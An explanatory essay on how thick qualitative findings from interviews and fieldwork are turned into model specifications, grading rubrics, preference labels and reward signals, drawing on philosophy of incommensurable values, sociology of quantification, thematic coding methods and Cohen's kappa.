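# Translating thick qualitative findings into model specifications, rubrics and reward signals

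## From an interview to a training signal: the steps and the terms

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. That alone does not make them behave as people would want, so developers train them further by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. This stage depends on judgements about good behaviour, which someone must turn into numbers before a training program can use them. Much of what researchers know about people's values comes instead as long accounts from interviews, focus groups (moderated group discussions) and fieldwork. In these accounts, the same remark can be kind in one situation and insulting in another, and a speaker's reasons matter as much as the judgement they reach. Turning such an account into a number takes several steps, which different people usually carry out,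 such as an interviewer, an analyst, a policy writer and an engineer.

### Thick and thin description

Qualitative researchers use the terms "thick description" and "thin description" to mark what such accounts contain and a number leaves out. The terms come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and anthropologists took them up after Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retold Ryle's story of two boys who rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One boy has a twitch, and the other is winking to a friend. A film of the two would show no difference, but the winker is deliberately sending a particular message to one person, in a code they both know, without letting the others present know. Ryle then adds a third boy, who makes the same movement when he parodies the clumsy wink to amuse his friends, and again when he practises the parody at home in front of a mirror.

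A thick description is an account of conduct that includes the context, intentions and shared meanings needed to understand it. A thin description keeps only standard, comparable features, often a number or a fixed category. For example, a thin description of a boy at a mirror is that he is rapidly contracting his right eyelid. A thick description is that he is rehearsing an imitation of a friend's clumsy wink, which he hopes will amuse an audience.

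Geertz admits that the winking boys are a little artificial, and follows them with an entry from his own field notes. In 1968 an informant told him how, in the highlands of central Morocco in 1912, Berber robbers killed two guests of a Jewish trader named Cohen and stole his goods. Local custom entitled Cohen to damages. He went out with an armed party from a tribe with which he had a trade pact, they seized the flocks of the robbers' tribe, and after long talks the two sides settled on five hundred sheep. The French, who had abolished such pacts on paper, took him for a spy, jailed him and kept the sheep. A thin entry (one man, five hundred sheep, one arrest) would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a reader decide whether Cohen had stolen the animals, collected a debt or aided rebels, because the answer depends on whether the reader interprets the events in Jewish, Berber or French terms.

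Geertz adds that what anthropologists call their data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions". This also applies to interview transcripts. The speaker interprets her own conduct as she describes it, and the interviewer's questions shape her account, so a transcript contains some interpretation before an analyst reads it.

Ryle and Geertz meant slightly different things by "thick description". According to Descombes, in *A confusion of tongues*, Ryle's thick description is a thin one plus adverbial information (he moved his eyelid deliberately, as a signal), whereas Geertz's anthropologist never obtains a thin description and works among the participants' conflicting interpretations. If Ryle is right, an engineer can record the bare act in the training data and add fields for intention, audience and setting. On Geertz's view, those fields would hold somebody's interpretation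 of the event, and another participant might fill them in differently.

Neither sense matches the split between qualitative and quantitative data. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) points out that some verbal data is thin, that several variables together can capture some thick elements, and that the distinction is one of degree. In one of its examples, a music-streaming service records how many clicks a listener makes before settling on a song but not whether she is working or has friends round. Thin descriptions persist because they let an institution apply one standard to millions of cases. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models could make thick descriptions more practical at that scale by partly automating how they are written and processed. Theirs is a position paper, and even if the proposal works, reinforcement learning will still need a numerical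 reward.

Commensuration means comparing different things by a common metric. People can compare a forest with a motorway by price, or an essay with a laboratory report by grade. In *A Sociology of Quantification*, Espeland and Stevens (2008) use "quantification" more generally to mean producing and communicating numbers, and they count the work it requires among its main sociological dimensions. Commensuration also takes work. If one chatbot response is tactful but vague and another is blunt but exact, somebody has to decide how much tact offsets how much vagueness before the first can get a 6 and the second a 7. Philosophers and sociologists have long argued about what people give up in accepting such a scale.

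### Specifications, rubrics, labels and rewards

A model specification is a document in which developers state how they want an AI model to behave. Some developers call it a constitution. One rule might be that the model should not present a guess as a fact. Such a rule covers behaviour in general, but a grader needs narrower criteria to assess a single response. A rubric is a list of these criteria, often with weights, such as "marks uncertain claims as uncertain, 3 points". The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that applies a rubric or specification to another model's output.

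Graders can also compare responses instead of awarding points. A preference label records that a grader judged one response better than another. People cannot compare every response that a training run produces, so developers often use these labels to train a second model, called a reward model. It outputs a number that estimates how favourably the graders would have judged a new response.

The reward signal is the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. It can come from a reward model or a rubric score. The language model produces a response to a prompt, the scoring system returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop repeats many times. The algorithm receives the score without the grader's reasons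 for it, so two responses with equal scores count the same even if the graders had opposite reasons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) mentions a common variant, direct preference optimization, which learns from preference data without a separate reward model.

### Four levels of measurement

Social scientists faced a similar problem long before language models existed, when they had to turn a word like "democracy" into a score that other people could check. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published a four-level framework for doing this in 2001. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts that framework to the evaluation of generative AI.

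The background concept is the broad set of meanings that people attach to a term. Researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that also explains how the concept connects to what can be observed. From this definition they build measurement instruments, which include annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules and procedures for combining scores. They apply the instruments to data to produce measurements. They then check whether the measurements are valid, and often go back and revise earlier steps, sometimes only because an instrument costs too much.

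Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". A researcher might narrow the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a published definition that covers dehumanizing or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. Wallach and colleagues consider this still too open. They want the definition to name particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and to specify how to combine the counts. In their example, the researcher adds up the occurrences in each output. The researcher then makes operational choices: whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers annotate, which examples and counterexamples go into their guidelines, and how to pilot the process.

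Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people take part in the argument. A disabled reader can object that a list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but she can do much less with a trained classifier. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, which offer only high-level definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understandings, which could conflict over, say, whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

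### The path from transcript to reward

The four levels from Wallach and colleagues fit the route from fieldwork to reward fairly well, although their paper is about evaluation and its example involves neither interviews nor training. Suppose a researcher wants to guide a chatbot that answers health questions, and interviews people about receiving bad medical news. An analyst attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of the transcripts to group and compare them. From many coded passages she builds a theme, which is a pattern of meaning. A policy writer turns the theme into a rule or a grading criterion, graders apply it, and their verdicts become rewards.

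| Stage | Invented example | Place in the measurement framework |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A woman recalls that her brother asked the doctor for survival figures at once, while she wanted a day before hearing any | Evidence about the background concept |
| Code | "Controlling the pace of bad news" | Systematization begins |
| Theme | People want to decide how much they learn, and when | Systematization continues |
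| Rule or criterion | Rule: find out how much the user wants to know before giving a prognosis. Criterion: 2 points if the response asks before it gives survival figures | The rule belongs to the systematized concept, if it is explicit enough; the criterion, with its scoring directions, is part of an instrument |
| Label or score | A grader prefers response B to response A, or gives B the 2 points | Measurement |
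| Reward | 0.8 for response B | A measurement in use as a training target |

The fit is loose in places. Turning a theme into a rule requires someone to decide what ought to happen, and measurement can't settle that. The interviews may show that these people wanted control over the pace of bad news, but not whether a chatbot should grant it to everyone, including a user who needs to act on the prognosis today. Rules in a specification also differ a great deal in how precisely they define the background concept. "Be considerate when discussing illness" is still close to that concept, and a grader who has only that sentence is in much the same position as the StereoSet crowdworkers.

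A reward model complicates the lower rows. It is an instrument that developers build from earlier measurements, the preference labels, so any fault in the labelling instructions can pass into it and then into the score of every new response. The last row goes beyond Adcock and Collier's scheme. A social scientist who scores countries for democracy can stop after publishing the scores, but in training the score is used to change the model being measured. Wallach and colleagues do consider what happens when people act on a measurement. They warn that someone who uses counts of demeaning text to suppress such text may also censor outputs for members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives.

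### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Much of the published research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, starts near the bottom of that table. The evidence is a 2026 review by Smart and colleagues, who chose four heavily cited papers on training models from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded those that use the term "value alignment" only in passing, which left 94. Two of them read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, each with two substantive answers and a "not applicable" option.

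Smart and colleagues found neither a definition nor a description of "values" in 79% of the papers. Yet 90% of the papers treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, typically by asking a person or another language model which of two responses was better. In 91%, the researchers did not identify any particular group of people whose values the model should follow. Smart and colleagues classed the treatment of values as thin in 66% of the papers and as thick in 3%, or about three papers.

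The 3% figure warrants some caution because annotators agreed on the thick-or-thin question only 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.239. Annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but kappa was slightly lower, at 0.221. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, while the fifteen rows of their reliability table average about 70%. The gap may arise because annotators settled some of their disagreements through discussion. The low agreement on thickness is partly due to the definitions. Smart and colleagues call a treatment of values thin when it is "entirely instrumental, evaluative and calculative" and thick when it is descriptive and situated in a society, which leaves a reader to decide how much social context is enough. Geertz used "thick" differently, for accounts of what people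 do. Smart and colleagues concede that their questions were hard to reduce to two or three answers, which is the same difficulty they were studying.

The choice of sample also skews the results. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback, so the high share of preference-based work among papers citing them is roughly what one would expect. Smart and colleagues make a similar point about the 87% that use utility maximization, which means choosing whatever scores highest on a single measure of benefit. A search that began from anthropology or participatory design would have found different papers, and the 2024 cut-off leaves out the most recent work. These limits do little to weaken the 79% figure, which concerns what papers that treat value alignment as a central topic say about values.

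*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper by Leike and others that Smart and colleagues quote, presents its method as agnostic about the ethical framework, provided that people supply enough feedback. A researcher could therefore argue that a training method doesn't need to define values. This is reasonable as a claim about content, since the same algorithm will learn from the labels of a Quaker meeting or a sales department, but it is less convincing about the form the feedback takes. In the medical example, the woman and her brother wanted opposite things from the same doctor, and each had reasons. Preference labels can carry that difference only if the prompts show which of the two is asking, or if someone has recorded who the graders were and why they chose as they did.

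## Why context-rich judgements resist a common scale

Even if the developer of the health chatbot records who is asking, she still has to put a number on each response, so responses to the woman who wanted a day before hearing survival figures and to the brother who wanted them at once end up on the same scale. Espeland and Stevens describe commensuration as turning qualities into quantities. A complaint such as "he told me before I was ready" becomes a 4 where a slower answer would have earned a 7, and whatever doesn't change the score drops out of the record, however careful the grader. This omission makes the scores useful because the developer can rank ten thousand of them and set a target for next month without keeping ten thousand explanations in mind.

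Espeland and Stevens also treat commensuration as a form of power, because whoever chooses the metric decides which differences count. If the scale for medical answers runs from "incomplete" to "complete", it favours the brother's idea of a good answer before any grader starts work. The woman can dispute a particular score, but the scale cannot record that an answer was too complete for her that afternoon. She could instead say that no such scale should apply, and Espeland and Stevens point out that calling something incommensurable also has political stakes.

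Kommers and colleagues build on the political scientist James C. Scott's argument in *Seeing like a State* that a state can't work with every citizen's wishes in the citizen's own words, so it imposes standard measures. These make some facts legible, meaning that the institution can take them in and process them, and leave others illegible. In their healthcare example, the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, while hospitals track things like length of stay and readmissions. A reinforcement-learning algorithm is a more extreme case, since the reward is its only information about how good a response was.

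### What standard measures hide and what they make possible

Later sociologists have studied the people who make the numbers. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, trace part of this research to the French statistical office, where two administrators became interested in the history of occupational categories because they had to update them. People must agree on what they are measuring before they can measure it, and they usually reach that agreement through negotiation. Berman and Hirschman (2018), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, review a study by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry of how experts built global indicators of human trafficking and violence against women. The experts could collect little new data, so earlier officials' records limited what they could count, a problem Merry calls "data inertia". Berman and Hirschman add that people fight over the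 choices behind a new number but tend to stop noticing them once the number is established.

A metric has little power if nobody adopts it. In Merry's study, a United Nations office worked hard on human rights indicators but failed to find an audience for them. The *U.S. News* law school rankings use simple arithmetic, yet deans spend much of their energy trying to move up them, and applicants, alumni and professors have come to see the profession through them. Porter (1994) argues that quantification changes the social world as well as describing it. A reward signal is more like the rankings than the indicators, but a dean could in principle ignore the rankings, whereas the training algorithm adjusts the model to whatever score it receives.

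Standard measures can still help people. Berman and Hirschman describe a researcher, Dawn Nafus, who was sceptical of self-tracking until a colleague pointed out that knowing a glucose level can be a matter of life and death for a diabetic. Mennicken and Espeland describe how Cicero used figures in 70 BC to argue that Gaius Verres had made indecent profits from tax collection. His calculations were suspect, but they gave people who had not been there something to check. A patients' group could do the same by counting how often a chatbot gives survival figures to users who haven't asked for them. Mennicken and Espeland warn against any single theory of what quantification does, and these cases support that warning.

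The useful examples of common scales mostly concern things that are easy to define. A National Academies publication on common metrics reports Bohrnstedt's view that social scientists have clear measures of age, marital status and number of children, but less clear measures of attitudes, values and beliefs. He observed that with the latter it is often uncertain whether the theory or the measure is at fault. Discarding information does little harm when it has no bearing on the decision. A doctor can ignore what a patient was thinking during a finger-prick glucose test, but the patient's thoughts are most of the evidence for whether someone broke bad news well.

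### No common unit, or no comparison at all

Philosophers have made the stronger claim that, for some pairs of options, no pair of numbers would be correct even if nobody minded the loss of detail. They call such options incommensurable, though Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Some writers mean only that the options lack a common unit. A person may know that oatmeal is a better breakfast for her than cereal without being able to say how much better, so she can rank them but can't put them on a scale with meaningful distances. This is already awkward for reinforcement learning, which responds to the size of rewards as well as their order.

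In the more demanding sense of incommensurability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* adopts, neither option is better than the other and they are not equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. Philosophers use the small improvement test to show that such a case isn't a tie.

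Let A be joining, B be staying, and A+ be joining with a slightly greater contribution to the war. The student prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B. If a scoring function *u* gave A and B equal scores, then *u*(A+) > *u*(A) would imply *u*(A+) > *u*(B), and he would have to prefer A+ to B. No scoring function can reproduce his judgements, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Decision theorists call this property Completeness, and every system that gives each response a single reward assumes it.

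There are three standard replies:

- **Ignorance.** One option really is better (or they really are equal), and the student doesn't know enough to tell. Wang answers that he could foresee exactly what he would achieve in the war and exactly how his mother would fare, and still find the choice hard.
- **Vagueness.** "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate which of the usual relations holds. John Broome's best-known argument for this view relies on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples, though the view also has simpler arguments in its favour.
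- **A fourth relation.** Ruth Chang argues that some options are "on a par", which means that they are comparable without being better, worse or equal. Mozart and Michelangelo are her example. Neither is the more creative, but imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang finds it implausible that one small step back up the line could make comparison impossible.

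These replies have different consequences for a reward signal. If the explanation is ignorance, there is a correct ranking, and better evidence could bring the scores closer to it. If the explanation is vagueness, a precise score settles a question that the meaning of "better" leaves open. If Chang is right, the two options can be compared, but a pair of scores can't represent how they compare.

It is easy to overstate how often this happens. Wang stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, and very different values often yield easy choices, such as his example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that a plurality of values does not by itself entail incommensurability. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy, honesty and other basic values have no common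 measure, and concludes that designers of AI systems have no right weighting to discover. Even if Berlin is right about the values, graders may find most pairs of chatbot responses easy to rank. How many pairs are like the student's choice is an empirical question.

A system that picks one option in a hard case may do nothing wrong. On the theory of justified choice that Amartya Sen calls maximization, an option is acceptable if no alternative is better, so the student may go or stay. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but unfitting for the student, who ought to deliberate. Two scores can't show whether an arbitrary pick is fitting, or even whether the case is hard, because a tie looks the same whether the options are equal or incommensurable. Wang treats large language models separately, since a chatbot can say that a choice is hard.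 Training data rarely contain that answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that people who compare responses generally have to prefer one and can't reply that the two are incomparable.

Decision-makers outside machine learning can compare options on several measures without combining them into one score. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating livers for transplant in the United States. For each policy, they recorded outcomes including total deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far the organs travelled. They could then rule out any policy that another matched or beat on every outcome, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A training algorithm needs a reward for each response immediately, and developers often supply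 one by adding up weighted scores. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that this allows enough helpfulness to offset a severe breach of safety.

Some people refuse on principle to compare certain goods. Joseph Raz considers a person who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The usual response is indignation, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than money, so a researcher who recorded the refusal as a very high price would misreport it. Chang replies that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a defect in the theory, but much of an interviewer's job is to learn about such conventions, so a participant's refusal to say how much privacy she would trade for convenience is a finding.

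### Whether a list of neutral features can capture "cruel"

A rubric writer might accept all this and still hope to define each quality exactly, one at a time. The obstacle here concerns what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "cruel", "tactful" or "patronising". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* characterises them as combining evaluation with non-evaluative description. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" mostly evaluate. ("Thick" applies here to words, whereas Geertz applied it to accounts of conduct.)

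The argument goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell, and Simon Blackburn gave it the name "shapelessness". Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes several later versions. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Cruel acts have little in common when someone describes them in neutral terms. Margaret Little lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap also causes pain, and it isn't cruel.
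2. What a neutral feature counts for depends on the other features present. In Simon Kirchin's example, it may be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who badly wants it, and kind to refuse it for the sake of her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it may be kinder after all. Such qualifications can continue indefinitely.
3. So a person who had only neutral descriptions of past cases, and no grasp of the concept, could not reliably tell which new cases were cruel.
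4. The best explanation is that no neutral similarity unites the cruel acts. What they share is that they are cruel.
5. A finite list of neutral features that picked out all and only the cruel acts would supply such a similarity, and the person in step 3 could simply apply it.
6. Therefore no finite list of neutral features captures the concept.

Bernard Williams used a similar idea to explain how an outsider learns a community's thick concepts. He thought an observer could follow how the concepts are used without sharing the community's values, but only by imaginatively grasping the evaluative point of using them.

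Someone who wants to penalise patronising responses might list "defines basic terms" and "praises the user for simple steps" as criteria. But defining "biopsy" is patronising to a cardiologist and considerate to a frightened patient. If the cardiologist is now the patient, she may want a term from another specialty defined, or she may be insulted by the definition. The writer can add a clause for each of these cases, but there will be others that the clauses don't cover.

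Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some morally neutral respect, so a table could in principle give the right verdict for every possible situation. Such a table would be no use to a grader, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that it would not amount to a set of moral principles either, because it would be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail and unable to explain anything.

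Step 4 is the weak point. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only that it might be true, and Kirchin concluded only that it is true for all we know. Väyrynen also explains step 3 differently. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and "painful" seems to need an understanding of pain, so the trouble with "cruel" may have nothing to do with its being a value word. This weakens the conclusions that philosophers have drawn about the nature of ethics. It helps the rubric writer less, because they still have no list and now have reason to expect the same problem with ordinary descriptive words.

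However, a rubric doesn't have to use neutral terms. The argument doesn't apply to a criterion such as "the response is not patronising", which keeps the word that the list was supposed to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about moral principles, which can be useful guides even when applying them takes judgement. A grader applying such a criterion has to provide the judgement, as the StereoSet crowdworkers did.

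### Learning the concept from examples

Engineers have built systems that recognise horses in photographs without first defining a horse. The systems learn from many labelled pictures how to label new ones. Perhaps a model can learn to apply "cruel" in the same way, without a list of criteria.

Some philosophers think that this possibility refutes shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how much descriptive information affects moral judgement. We may think someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Children learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If the cases followed no pattern in how things are, it is hard to see what the children could have learned. Tsu (2013), in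 *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, examines their objection that words apply to things because of how those things are, and finds that it gives no compelling reason to abandon shapelessness. A defender of McDowell can grant that there is a pattern and hold that only someone with the concept can see it.

Delphi, a 2021 system that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions, learned in this way from pairs of texts and judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticised the assumption that such pairs are enough, arguing that ethics essentially involves debate and that taking part requires agency, which language models lacked. This is an objection to calling Delphi's outputs moral judgements. A judge model in a training run only needs to label new cases as people would, and the objection doesn't show that a model can't learn to do this.

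A language model also differs from the outsider in step 3 because it has learned from vast amounts of text in which people call one another cruel, deny it and give their reasons. It never had to work from neutral descriptions alone. If it applies "cruel" well to new cases, the philosophical argument is largely unchanged, but much of the practical worry is removed because a developer can have a working grader without a definition. Although the model's parameters are a finite set of neutral numbers, nobody can read them as criteria, and testers can confirm that its verdicts match people's only on the cases they try.

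Learning from examples therefore answers part of the argument, but only under some conditions. The examples have to include the details that decided the judgement. If a record says only that an adult refused a child chocolate, neither a person nor a model can tell whether the refusal was cruel. A model also learns the usage of whoever supplied the labels, and that usage can be wrong. Väyrynen distinguishes the cases to which a word correctly applies from those to which competent users believe it applies. A group of graders can share a mistaken idea of what is patronising to deaf users, for example. A deaf reader can't correct a model trained on such labels by pointing to a faulty clause, which is one reason some developers store judged cases where people can consult them.

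### Processing thick descriptions at scale

Kommers and colleagues propose automating part of the work of thick description, relying on the same skill with language that until recently only human analysts had. At present, a researcher who studies anger on social media might write a code, in this case a paragraph on how enraged people change their punctuation, and assistants then use it to score each post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). The next study needs a new code. Their most concrete suggestion is to have a model write a suitable code for each situation and then apply it, while professional coders check a sample.

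They name five challenges, several of which restate the difficulties above:

- **Context.** Meaning depends on context, and a list of variables such as country, language and ethnicity does not supply enough of it. This is close to Kirchin's point about the chocolate.
- **Plural interpretations.** The same gesture or phrase can mean different things to different people, and a system should keep those readings apart. Kommers and colleagues cite research in which language models pick out "dog whistles", phrases that sound harmless to most listeners and carry a controversial message to a few.
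- **Insiders and analysts.** Both the people who live an experience and the scholars who study it have something to contribute. A gambler talks of hitting it big where an AI researcher talks of sparse rewards.
- **Content and amount.** Asking what an experience meant to someone is a different question from asking how meaningful it was on a numerical scale, and no one has a reliable way to get from the first answer to the second.
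- **Change.** Meanings shift over time, and measuring them can itself shift them. People rate the same events as more or less meaningful when the story around the events changes.

Kommers and colleagues leave open whether models can write descriptions that approach a human expert's. They warn that the system might apply one culture's standard everywhere while appearing sensitive to all of them, which would be harder to notice than the flaws of an openly crude metric. It might also work well and give a repressive state an efficient way to read its citizens' private lives. They answer the objection that powerful institutions would not want to use such descriptions well by arguing that political solutions need the technology to exist first, which is true but doesn't make those solutions more likely.

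The difficulty is narrower for model training. Kommers and colleagues say they want to make meaning legible to institutions and are not addressing what goes on inside AI models. Hospital staff can read a description of a patient's circumstances and act on it without scoring anything, whereas reinforcement learning needs a scalar, or single-number, reward. Even their own coding example ends in a score from 0 to 3, and they expect every metric to fail eventually as a proxy for what people care about, which would include a score that a model derives from a thick description.

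The proposal could still help a developer. A judge model could write a short account of who is asking, what they seem to want and how the response would strike them before it scores a response about survival figures. The same response might then earn a high score when the brother asks and a low one when his sister does, whereas a fixed criterion would give it the same score for both. But two responses that are on a par would still receive numbers that rank one above the other or make them equal, and only the numbers would reach the training algorithm. If the developer wants the account itself to affect what the model learns, she has to supply it in another form, such as written guidance or worked examples that the model is trained to read.

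## How researchers code interviews and field notes

Writing guidance from interviews starts with the transcripts, which are usually too long to keep in mind at once. *How to Analyse Interviews* (Crabtree, 2026) describes a study in which interviews with fifty people, about fifteen minutes each, filled 178 pages. Researchers manage this by coding the transcripts, though the order of work differs between research traditions. The steps below mostly follow grounded theory, a method for building a theory out of data, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967.

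### From passages to themes

The analyst first decides where each passage begins and ends. A tweet is already a unit, but an interview has to be divided, and McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, warn that the choice of segments can change what the data mean. Suppose the woman in the medical example tells her interviewer, "Oh, he was very thorough. He'd got the survival chart out before I'd sat down." If the analyst cuts after the first sentence, she seems to be praising her doctor, though the second sentence suggests a complaint. Field notes are harder to divide, because sometimes only the researcher who made the observations can interpret them.

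In open coding, the analyst labels passages without a fixed list. She might label this one "figures before she was ready". She then compares each newly coded passage with those that already have the same code, which Glaser and Strauss called constant comparison. Suppose a second patient complains that his doctor talked for ten minutes before getting to the figures. His complaint seems to be the opposite of the woman's, but in both cases the doctor chose the moment. The analyst renames the code "controlling the pace of bad news" and writes a memo explaining why. Glaser and Strauss wanted memos to show that a category came from the data and wasn't speculation. A policy writer could also read the memo later to find out why the analyst grouped two opposite complaints. The analyst can stop adding to a category when she learns nothing more about it from new passages, which grounded theorists call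 saturation.

Open coding can produce hundreds of labels. In focused coding, the analyst merges and refines them into a smaller set. If several people will share the work, they record the set in a codebook. Content analysts, who sort text into categories and often count the results, give each code a name, a description, signs to look for and examples. Sometimes they add rules for doubtful cases. They then try the codebook on part of the data before coding the rest. An entry for the medical interviews might read as follows:

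| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Code | Controlling the pace of bad news |
| Definition | The speaker describes who decided when, or how fast, they learned something distressing |
| Include | Complaints that news came too early or too late; praise for a doctor who asked first |
| Exclude | Complaints about wording alone |
| Example | "He'd got the survival chart out before I'd sat down" |
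| Rule for doubtful cases | If the speaker objects to both pace and wording, apply both codes |

The analyst builds themes from the codes. Braun and Clarke write in *One size fits all?* that a code usually captures one facet of the data, whereas a theme draws several facets together around a central idea. They complain that researchers often present topics as themes. One study of patients with multiple sclerosis, for instance, reported "facilitators" and "barriers" to talking about stress with a clinician, but these headings only group answers on the same subject. Their example of a real theme is "weight-loss activity as good for every woman", from a study in which participants wrote stories about losing weight. In the medical example, "timing of information" would be a topic and "people want to decide how much they learn, and when" a theme. A policy writer can argue with the theme or turn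 it into a rule, but can learn from the topic only what people talked about.

### Agreement between coders, or one analyst's interpretation

Braun and Clarke, psychologists who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, divide the method into three families. In the first, which they call "coding reliability", researchers fix a codebook early, and two or more people apply it separately and measure how often they agree. These researchers treat an analyst's perspective as a possible source of bias. In the second, researchers use a codebook to organise the work, often because a team has a deadline, but they don't usually judge quality by agreement.

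The third approach is Braun and Clarke's own, reflexive thematic analysis. The analyst reads the material closely, codes it without a codebook, and develops provisional themes, which she revises and names as she returns to the data and writes. One analyst can do all of this. Braun and Clarke object to the phrase "themes emerged" because it hides the analyst's role in choosing and shaping them. They also consider agreement scores meaningless here, since a second analyst with a different background could reasonably build different themes.

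Braun and Clarke admire a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong in which one researcher, Ho, drew on his own experience of hiring such workers and of being a junior nurse to consider what participants had left unsaid. A researcher from the first family might worry that Ho's experience as an employer would bias him toward the employer's side. Braun and Clarke answer that every analyst interprets data from a particular position and should reflect on it openly. This lets readers take Ho's position into account, but it doesn't show them what a domestic worker would have found in the same interviews.

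Many researchers combine the two outlooks. McDonald and colleagues (2019) examined papers from two large conferences on human–computer interaction between 2016 and 2018. Of the 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 139 mentioned some way of reaching agreement and 32 reported a measure of it. *Performing Rigor* (McDonald and Seberger, 2026) analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 paper and found that interpretive commitments still coexist with expectations about agreement.

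McDonald and colleagues recommend measuring agreement when several people code different parts of a large dataset, when the codes are fixed in advance, or when the results will include frequencies. They advise against it when codes are only a step towards a theory, and they warn that strict reliability requirements can exclude minority perspectives. On this advice, a researcher who tells a developer that 60% of patients objected to early survival figures should show that two coders would identify the same patients as objecting. This matters less if she is trying to learn why the figures upset people.

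### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of passages to which two coders give the same label. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* shows the problem with two coders who classify everything as "bug fix". They agree 100% of the time, and they would do so without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

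Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each one is about controlling the pace of bad news:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Coder A: no** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder says yes to 30% of the passages. If they did this at random, both would say yes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would say no with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. The coders achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

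Kappa depends on how common the code is. If the coders had both said yes to 40 passages and no to 40, and disagreed on the rest as before, they would still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. This explains why, in Smart and colleagues' review of alignment papers, the question with 75.1% agreement had a lower kappa than the one with 52.8%. Their figures imply chance agreement of about 0.68 on the first question and 0.38 on the second.

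Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.52 counts as "moderate". Landis and Koch described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related statistic called alpha, says that researchers customarily require at least 0.800 and that 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. Alpha for the table above is 0.53, so coders whose agreement is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale fall below Krippendorff's minimum. One paper in the conference survey reported a kappa of 0.54 and presented it as a sign that the codebook left room for subjectivity.

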